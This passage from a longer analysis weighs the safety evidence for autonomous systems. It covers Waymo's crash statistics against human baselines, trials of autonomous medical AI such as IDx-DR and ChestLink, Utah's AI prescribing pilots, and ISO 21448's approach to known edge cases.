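The first correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so for every 68 in police records there are about 100 in total. Waymo therefore raises the baseline to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction, the baseline would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and reporting may be better or worse in the cities where Waymo operates. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to the baseline for serious injuries, so it doesn't affect the 95% figure.

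The second adjustment is for location. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the number of miles its cars drive there. It can't do the same for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human baseline | Difference |
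|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human baseline does, so the estimated improvement in any one city depends heavily on the accuracy of that baseline.

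The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while the company would expect 404 from human drivers. They had seven with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than expected, a reduction of 94.8%. Dividing 55 by 0.948 gives 58 expected crashes, so about three happened. The figures for individual cities imply that two were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

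Three is a small count, and luck could have made it lower than the cars' true average. Under the Poisson model, the 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the true average for that distance were 8.77, the cars would have had three or fewer such crashes only 2.5% of the time. But even 8.77 is only 15% of the baseline of 58, so the interval for the reduction runs from 85% to 99%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. A sceptic would do better to question the baseline, though it would have to be more than six times too high for chance to explain the difference.

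The count of three may still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The count was also three in Waymo's figures to December 2025, against about 38 expected, so the company added no serious crashes over the next 100 million miles, when human drivers would have had about 20. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes one case that could be added. In Scottsdale in June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. If five such cases were pending and all of them counted, the total would be eight, still 86% below the 58 expected.

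### What the deaths can show

News reports describe three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025, and NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that had yielded to a pedestrian, according to the company. Another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled (Boing Boing, 2025). The third crash was in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a car hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an unoccupied Waymo, which was slowing down.

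Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles are too few to establish that Waymo's death rate is lower than human drivers'. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, or one per 45 million miles. That is more frequent than the national figure of one death per 92 million miles, partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts against both drivers. At the local rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove.

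The 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which includes the six expected at the human rate. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had two or fewer about 6% of the time. The evidence favours Waymo somewhat but falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the company says it hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately. The descriptions of the crashes are more reassuring than the count, because the known accounts don't suggest that a robotaxi's driving error began the fatal sequence. However, we can't tell from them how often such an error will eventually kill someone.

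### The independent study

IIHS, which car insurers fund, examined an earlier and smaller part of the record, from 2021 to 2024. It counted 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The driverless rate was 68% lower, with an uncertainty interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

The mix of cities hardly affects the overall figure, even though Waymo did more than half its driving in Phoenix and human drivers did not. Weighting each city's human crash rate by the miles Waymo drove there gives 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

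The judgement about which crashes a person would have reported is weaker, because three researchers made it by reading the companies' own descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to apply a similar written rule to a comparable set of crashes, and classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 61% below the human rate.

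The Austin result, 4% above the human rate, is nearly meaningless because it is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. The uncertainty interval runs from 88% fewer crashes to almost four times as many. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes with cyclists in the IIHS data, 19% above the human rate, is similarly uncertain because it is based on only three crashes. In Waymo's larger dataset, injury crashes with cyclists are 86% below the human baseline.

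### Why the San Francisco figures disagree

IIHS put Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco 35% below the human rate, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Much of the gap arises because the 35% figure covers all reportable crashes, including those that only dented a car. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found five in 16 million Waymo miles, or 0.31 per million against 1.28 for human drivers, a 76% reduction. With so few crashes, the uncertainty interval runs from 43% to 92%, which includes Waymo's 90%.

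The 35% may also be too low because police record minor crashes inconsistently, as Streetsblog suggests. The IIHS data give this some support. Injury crashes are 53% of police-reported crashes in the San Francisco area but 29% in Phoenix. If police around San Francisco record fewer minor collisions, human drivers there look safer than they are. Part of the difference comes from state reporting rules, since Arizona requires people to report damage above $300 and California only above $1,000.

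The two human baselines differ even more than the results. Waymo's baseline of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles is more than five times IIHS's 1.28. Waymo corrected for unreported crashes, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5, and IIHS did not. The remaining factor of about 3.6 probably comes mostly from Waymo's focus on the city and its busiest districts. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city.

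IIHS's baseline is probably too low for central San Francisco, where driving is harder than in the suburbs. Waymo's baseline should be a better match but relies more on modelling. Even the comparison least favourable to Waymo, between its current injury rate and IIHS's uncorrected baseline, puts Waymo 48% below human drivers. The evidence that Waymo has a lower injury rate than human drivers in San Francisco is much stronger than the evidence that the rate is 90% lower.

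### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison that doesn't need police reports. The comparison used liability claims, in which someone seeks payment for damage or injury, from 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

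The researchers also compared Waymo with people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have more modern safety equipment. The reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo's advantage barely shrank, which addresses much of the concern that better equipment in new cars makes up for worse driving.

Claims are a useful check because the person who was hit usually makes them, so nobody has to guess whether a collision was worth reporting. But people mostly claim against the party they think was at fault, so the comparison shows little about crashes in which others run into a robotaxi. Waymo's involvement also makes the study less independent than the IIHS one.

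### Who runs into whom?

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed federal reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in the remaining four.

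An earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, covered 45 crashes from the previous six months. Of the 41 that involved a driving error, 37 seemed mostly or wholly the fault of other people. Waymo's clearest failure was a front wheel that came off in Austin.

These reviews depend on descriptions that Waymo wrote, and such descriptions can mislead. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, data on the point of contact showed an automated car striking another vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model that read only the companies' descriptions identified this in seven. The contact data also showed that in the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. The pattern in the reviews is therefore real, even if the companies' wording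 exaggerates it.

IIHS found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended at a 40% lower rate than cars driven by people, although the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. This is some evidence that Waymo's cars don't often cause these collisions by braking for no good reason, because if they did, people would run into them more than they run into one another.

A robotaxi can also cause a crash without hitting anything. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not cleared to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV pulling around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

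Waymo excludes this crash from its comparison because it counts only crashes in which something hits its car. The rule is reasonable because police data also leave out vehicles that were not hit. It still favours robotaxis if they stop in odd places more often than people do. The effect on the totals is small so far, since only two of the 78 crashes were of this kind.

### Objections to the evidence

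IIHS is independent, but it had to use the mileage that Waymo published. For the 68% reduction to reflect no real difference, Waymo would have had to report about three times its true mileage, which is hard to believe because the figure is easy to check against the size of its fleet. Crashes missing from the data are a more realistic concern. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a consent order with NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo replies that a federal order requires it to report crashes and that its sensors are unlikely to miss one involving an injury or an airbag.

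**Waymo's cars drive on a limited set of roads.** They travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), in cities that get little snow. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Leaving freeways out of the baseline makes the comparison fairer, but the results then provide almost no evidence about freeway driving.

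**The cars are often empty.** Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often automated and human crashes cause injury. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags fire even when the car is empty, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore make the injury figures look better, but they don't explain the whole improvement.

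**The crash record reflects help from remote workers as well as the cars' own driving.** A Waymo can request information from a remote worker when its system is uncertain what to do. After one of the company's cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US crash investigator. Waymo says that an outside audit found the arrangement consistent with autonomous driving. That seems right, since the car does the driving, but the record does not show how safe the cars would be with fewer remote workers or a broken connection.

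**The crash figures leave out other harms, such as blocked ambulances and added traffic.** Streetsblog cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's do. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall. That threshold is too low when its cars replace human driving, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo could drive five miles for each human mile it replaced and still reduce injuries. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride, or that wouldn't otherwise have happened, adds some risk from its first mile.

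Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, adds that cities have many better ways to prevent deaths, even if the technology proves safer. That may be true, but it is a reason to use those methods alongside robotaxis. The title’s claim is now out of date for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, though it remains accurate for deaths and for most other companies.

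### Why there are no rates for Tesla, Zoox or the Chinese fleets

Other American operators publish few or no mileage figures, and the federal crash reports don't fill the gap.

Tesla is the hardest American company to judge. Understanding AI found that Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, but that it redacts almost everything important from its reports, including the account of what happened. Futurism's *Wreck Less* reports three crashes in about 7,000 miles during the first month of Tesla's robotaxi service. That rate is high, but the federal reporting rules then covered some very minor incidents, and 7,000 miles is less than many people drive in a year.

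Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, including some with a test driver on board. IIHS judged ten of Zoox's crashes from 2021 to 2024 to be reportable. It could not calculate a crash rate for Zoox or for Cruise, which had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation.

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service in China, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove the public's posts about crashes. A few incidents still become known. In April, Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

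None of these companies can use Waymo's results as evidence of its own safety, because their software, sensors and operating domains are different. Better federal data would allow each to be judged on its own record. In April, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, keep one record per crash and forbid companies to redact whole descriptions. IIHS had to reduce 1,692 overlapping records to 977 incidents before it could begin its study. It also wants reports to distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only advises it. Waymo told Claims Journal that it supports stronger reporting requirements, which it says it already meets voluntarily.

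## How has medicine tested machines that decide without a doctor?

Medicine has produced some of the clearest tests of machines that work alone, though mostly in narrow jobs such as looking for one disease. The tests are clear because a hospital can show the same eye photographs to a machine and a panel of specialists, then count the machine's mistakes. Taxi rides are much harder to test this way because there is no agreed set of correct answers for driving across a city.

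### Sensitivity, specificity and pass marks

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. A trial needs a pass mark for each, because a machine that sent everyone to a specialist would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Most systems calculate a risk score and refer patients who score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but sends more healthy people for examinations they don't need.

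Medical researchers can set the pass marks before a trial begins, so a company cannot choose ones that suit its machine after seeing the results. Such trials are practical because many diseases are common enough for a few hundred patients to give a useful answer. Specialists can also examine the same patients and catch whatever the machine misses. Serious crashes are too rare for a trial of that size, so researchers studying self-driving cars mostly compare records afterwards, and they choose the human baseline when the cars' results already exist.

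### The trial behind IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of the harm. IDx-DR, which its maker now calls LumineticsCore (*Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*), is an AI system that checks for the disease in photographs taken by clinic staff and decides whether the patient should see a specialist. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty to be approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

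The evidence came from a trial, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. To establish the right answer for each patient, known as the reference standard, certified photographers took wide, three-dimensional photographs and scanned the layers of the retina, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the results. The graders had more information than the machine, so they could find disease that an ordinary photograph might not show.

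The pass marks were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. IDx-DR passed with 87.2% and 90.7%, and it could grade the photographs of 96.1% of patients. The 95% confidence interval for specificity, 88.3% to 92.7%, is entirely above the pass mark. The interval for sensitivity is wider, from 81.8% to 91.2%, because only 198 patients had the disease, so the trial doesn't show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above 85%.

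The researchers called these "superiority" endpoints, but the machine had to beat the pass marks, not doctors. It missed about 25 of the 198 patients with disease, and a good eye specialist might have missed fewer. But *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* cites a finding that only half of people with poorly controlled diabetes get the yearly screening they need. A perfect specialist who sees half the patients would find 50% of the disease, while a machine with 87% sensitivity in every clinic would find 87%. The human baseline for a screening machine should therefore include patients who don't get examined.

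The manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use the system, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This seems fair for a nurse who cannot check the machine's reading. It also gives the company a reason to set a low threshold for flagging disease, because a missed case could lead to a lawsuit, while the burden of a false alarm falls mostly on the patient and the specialist.

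### When the experts disagree

The same machine can pass or fail depending on the reference standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded images under two sets of criteria. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under the European criteria and 68% under the international ones, so it would have met the American mark of 85% only under the European criteria.

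Part of the gap arises because the two schemes set different thresholds for referral, so the machine can't be right under both. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy, the most dangerous form, was only about 62–64%, which is harder to explain this way, though some of the patients it under-graded may still have been referred for a milder form.

Mistakes by the graders also distort the results. If they misjudge 5% of patients, a perfect machine will appear to be wrong about those patients, and a machine that has learned to copy the graders' mistakes will appear perfect. Waiting to see who loses their sight would settle some disputes, but it would take years, and doctors could hardly leave patients untreated for that long.

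### The same machine in a different clinic

How far a doctor can trust a referral depends on how common the disease is. In the IDx-DR trial, 24% of patients had it, and at that rate about three in four of the machine's referrals would be correct. In a clinic where 5% have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only one referral in three correct, because more of the patients tested would be healthy and some of them would be wrongly referred.

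*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* describes an Australian trial of a different system, which referred 17 of 193 patients, only two of whom had disease serious enough to need referral. Its specificity was still 92%, slightly higher than IDx-DR's in the American trial. Dirty lenses and reflections caused many of the false alarms.

Accuracy can also suffer because the new clinic works differently. In a study published in 2020, Google researchers observed their own retinal system in clinics in Thailand and found that it rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Some nurses were taking them in rooms that were too bright. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to travel to a specialist, possibly unnecessarily. A hospital that buys a machine based on a trial elsewhere should therefore run it alongside its own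 staff first, with its own cameras and patients.

### From eyes to chest X-rays

Other retinal systems have followed. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* lists EyeArt as the second system to win FDA approval for use without human evaluation, with a reported sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 88%. Those figures don't show that it outperforms IDx-DR, because the patients and graders were different. A Spanish before-and-after study of NaIA-RD covered more than 42,000 patients. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that, used autonomously, the system cut clinicians' workload more than fourfold and missed no sight-threatening cases.

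Chest X-rays show many diseases, so a machine that reads every X-ray without a radiologist would need to be good at many tasks. Developers have chosen an easier approach, in which the machine signs off the X-rays it rates as almost certainly normal and radiologists read the rest. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, received European certification for such a system, ChestLink, in 2022.

Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink in 2023 on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, using thoracic radiologists' readings as the reference standard. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), while the original radiology reports had identified 72.3%. The comparison probably overstates ChestLink's advantage, because a radiologist who sees an old, healed fracture may leave it out of the report if it doesn't matter to the patient.

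Because of this caution, ChestLink cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which would have spared the radiologists 8% of their reading. It also cleared the ten abnormal ones it had missed, so about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. Only one of the ten was critical. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the radiologists use the time they save, which a study of old images can't measure.

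The best test is a randomized trial. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening in which AI decided whether a scan needed one reader or two. Results published in 2025 showed that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. Results reported in 2026 showed that AI did not increase the rate of cancers appearing between screening rounds, which are often ones that screening missed, by more than the non-inferiority margin fixed in advance. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial is strong evidence for AI as an assistant but doesn't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans.

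### Which doctors should an algorithm replace?

These trials produce a single result for the whole profession, though some doctors are much better than others. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023), Feng, Hong and colleagues compare the machine with one doctor at a time and replace only the doctors it clearly beats.

Tests that compare a machine with doctors start with two rates. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of sick people correctly flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy people wrongly flagged. Each doctor has one pair of rates, while a machine has a different pair for each threshold it could use to flag disease. Plotting all of the machine's pairs gives its ROC curve. If a doctor's pair lies below the curve, some threshold would let the machine catch more disease with no more false alarms.

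Studies usually compare a machine with the average doctor, which can make the machine look better than it is. For example, two equally skilled doctors might each have a true positive rate equal to the square root of their false positive rate. The cautious one wrongly flags 64% of healthy patients and catches 80% of sick ones, while the relaxed one wrongly flags 4% and catches 20%. On average, they flag 34% of healthy patients and catch 50% of sick ones. A machine with exactly their skill, set to flag 34% of healthy patients, would catch 58% of sick ones. It appears eight points better than the average doctor only because the two doctors chose different thresholds. Feng and colleagues point out that this happens whenever the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate bends downwards, and that studies claiming machines outperform doctors have largely overlooked it.

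Comparing the machine with individual doctors avoids that illusion, but each doctor's record is small. Suppose the machine catches 60% of cases at the same false positive rate as the doctor. A doctor who caught 4 out of 10 looks worse, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%, so chance could explain the difference. For a doctor who caught 40 out of 100, the interval runs from about 30% to 50%, so the machine is very probably better.

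Feng and colleagues do this for both error rates at once. They form a region of plausible values around each doctor's pair of error rates, compare it with the machine's curve, and choose a threshold for the machine if it takes over. They tried a conventional version and a Bayesian one, and the Bayesian version replaced more doctors and improved the results further. The method keeps doctors who are comparable to the machine or better, but it also keeps those whose records are too short to judge, so being kept does not prove a doctor's skill.

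The data came from free check-ups that China offers to couples planning a pregnancy, where doctors had recorded whether they expected an abnormal outcome. The researchers used one part of the data to compare the doctors with the algorithm and another to test the resulting mix of doctors and algorithm. At the 95% level, the algorithm outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. Replacing them raised the overall true positive rate by 46.6% and reduced the false positive rate by 10.1%. The method replaced 53.3% of doctors in rural clinics and 37.1% in urban ones.

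The algorithm was not very good. Given one couple with an abnormal outcome and one without, it would rank the first as riskier about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It still beat nearly half the doctors, which suggests that these outcomes are hard for anyone to predict from a check-up. The result is weak support for replacing doctors in work they do well.

The method also assumes that each doctor applies the same threshold to every patient. Feng and colleagues give the example of a doctor who hesitates to label older couples high-risk, out of sympathy for their wish to have a child. That doctor would look less accurate than the machine while understanding the risks just as well. A correct warning could also count as an error if the couple acted on it and had a healthy baby. The test is good for finding doctors whose decisions deserve a closer look, but I would not dismiss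 a doctor based on the results without asking why their decisions differed.

### Utah's prescribing machines

IDx-DR had to pass a trial before clinics could use it, whereas Utah is collecting much of its evidence while patients use the machines. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for one company for up to 12 months, and can extend that period, to learn whether the rules should change.

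The first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in early 2026. The company's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants but no controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle, and the system checks a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers are complicated or contradictory, it must pass the case to a physician.

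In October a second company, Nolla Health, won approval for an AI that issues new prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI treats only adults, excludes severe acne, and chooses from preapproved topical treatments. A mistake with an acne treatment is likely to be much less serious than one with a blood thinner, so acne is a sensible place to begin.

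Both pilots loosen human review in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite the word "draft" in its title, sets out Doctronic's original stages. Bruce (2026) describes Nolla's stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

| Review by physicians | Doctronic | Nolla |
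|---|---|---|
| Before each prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| After each prescription goes out | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A sample only | 5–10% each month | Weekly |

The AI replaces the physician only from the second stage, when a mistake can reach the patient before a doctor sees it.

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a second stage of 500 patients, which would end with the 600th patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter scheme, in which two independent physicians approve each early prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that forbids it from prescribing in certain cases, such as when the patient is pregnant.

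### What a stage without errors would show

If physicians found no errors in Nolla's first 100 patients, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 patients without an error, the bound would be 0.6%. That may be low enough for a cream that irritates the skin, but 500 patients are too few to rule out rare, severe harm. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 95% chance of not appearing among them.

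By the same rule, Doctronic's first 250 patients could lower the bound to 1.2%, but only for all its drugs taken together. With 190 drugs, that is barely more than one patient per drug, so a fault in how the system handles blood thinners could easily go unnoticed. The state has since improved its requirement considerably. Each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move.

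The final stage is better at catching common errors than rare ones. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten are dangerous. A 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. Physicians would learn more by checking a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs than by checking the same share for every drug.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports some disagreement between physicians and the AI in the first five months, all of them in the pilot's first stage. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The first physician agreed with about 66 of those and wanted more information on the rest. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases, which left about two that neither had approved. The AI declined to renew the other 28, and physicians thought it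 had been too cautious with about nine of them.

Doctronic can cite either 91% or 97% agreement between its AI and physicians. The lower figure is fairer because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI, so the extra review could only raise the rate. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and seeing the AI's answer before giving their own may have inclined them to accept it. The state has begun an independent review. A better test would have physicians decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answer.

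State officials said in a State of Utah presentation that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. That is encouraging because it compares the AI with a human baseline, but doctors can agree and all be wrong. The American College of Physicians is right to object that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It adds that a renewal request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. How much this matters in practice depends on how often doctors use that chance, and Doctronic's proposal says that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

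Measured agreement also depends on what researchers compare. Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched theirs in only 81%. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the analysis helped persuade officials to go ahead, although urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription.

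By about April, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office did not have robust evidence of benefits, which it planned to measure later. Testers who tried to manipulate the system found weaknesses.

### Who pays, and what stops a pilot

Utah has waived its power to punish certain conduct, but patients can still sue. The companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure themselves, and their terms of service may not broadly disclaim liability. Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that covers its AI. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives no minimum coverage, so one bad rule about drug interactions could still cost more than a small company can pay.

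Every prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says this guarantees that someone is accountable for each order, and that licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. Yet in the Doctronic agreement, the state promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. That protection is reasonable for someone who never saw the case, but it weakens the guarantee. Patients could still sue, and the physician could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision the system made.

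Federal as well as state law technically bars AI programs from handling prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own requirements. Federal regulators could therefore stop a pilot that Utah supports if they changed their position.

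Utah can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. For pilots like Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The report triggers an immediate pause, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. The original Doctronic agreement has no automatic pause. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can ask for a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate.

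Critics have already asked the state to use its discretion to stop the pilot. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for Doctronic's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the ground that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason during the first stage, but it will no longer apply once the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy.

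An automatic pause is the better safeguard because nobody has to be persuaded before it takes effect. But it works only if the company learns of the harm. A patient who has a bad reaction may go to an emergency department where the staff don't know that an AI wrote the prescription. Utah could find many of these cases by matching the pilots' patients with hospital records instead of waiting for complaints.

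## What should be done about situations the system is known to handle badly?

In September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. None of the incidents caused a collision, and the fleet's injury rate was still far below that of human drivers. But the company couldn't decide from that rate what to do about a fault it had found in software that thousands of cars shared.

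### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with cars that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), it leaves component faults to another standard and excludes cyberattacks, but it does cover remote workers who can influence the car's decisions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes two causes of such behaviour, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. For example, a designer may never have specified what the car should do at a flooded road, or the camera may be unable to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard's term for the circumstance that exposes the weakness is "triggering condition".

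ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain that developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios and reduce it to an acceptable level. Developers can't do this for scenarios nobody has thought of, so they must use statistical testing to show that the risk from those is low enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this remaining risk but does not supply figures such as the probability of hazardous scenarios.

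The number of known hazards is a poor measure of danger, since one common hazard can do more harm than a hundred rare ones. A long list of known hazards may also mean that the developer searched thoroughly. A regulator that penalised long lists would give companies a reason to stop looking for hazards.

### Five options for a flooded road

A developer that knows about an edge case can fix the system, exclude the situation from the operating domain, detect it and use a fallback, refer it to a person, or accept the risk and disclose it. ISO 21448 has headings for system modification, functional restrictions and handing over authority. It also allows some risk to remain, as long as the developer has set criteria for how much is acceptable.

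Suppose that over 10 million trips, human drivers would fail 200 times and the machine would fail 50 times, injuring someone each time. The road is flooded on 100 of those trips. The machine would fail on 20 of them, and human drivers would fail on one.

The machine is four times as safe as people overall but 20 times as dangerous on flooded roads. Only one trip in 100,000 is on a flooded road, but these trips account for 40% of the machine's failures. The difference on flooded roads is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the machine's failure rate there starts at about 13% and the interval for people ends at about 5%.

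The machine should drive if human drivers were the only alternative, because it would prevent 150 failures. But the developer has other options, and the table shows what each could achieve under invented but plausible assumptions.

| Option | Assumption | Failures in 10 million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and disclose | Nothing changes | 50 |
| Fix | The machine becomes as good as a person on flooded roads | 31 |
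| Exclude flooded roads | People make exactly those 100 trips | 31 |
| Exclude heavy rain | People make 500,000 trips, including all 100 on flooded roads | 39 |
| Detect and stop | The car recognises 90 of the 100 floods, and three of its stops go wrong | 35 |
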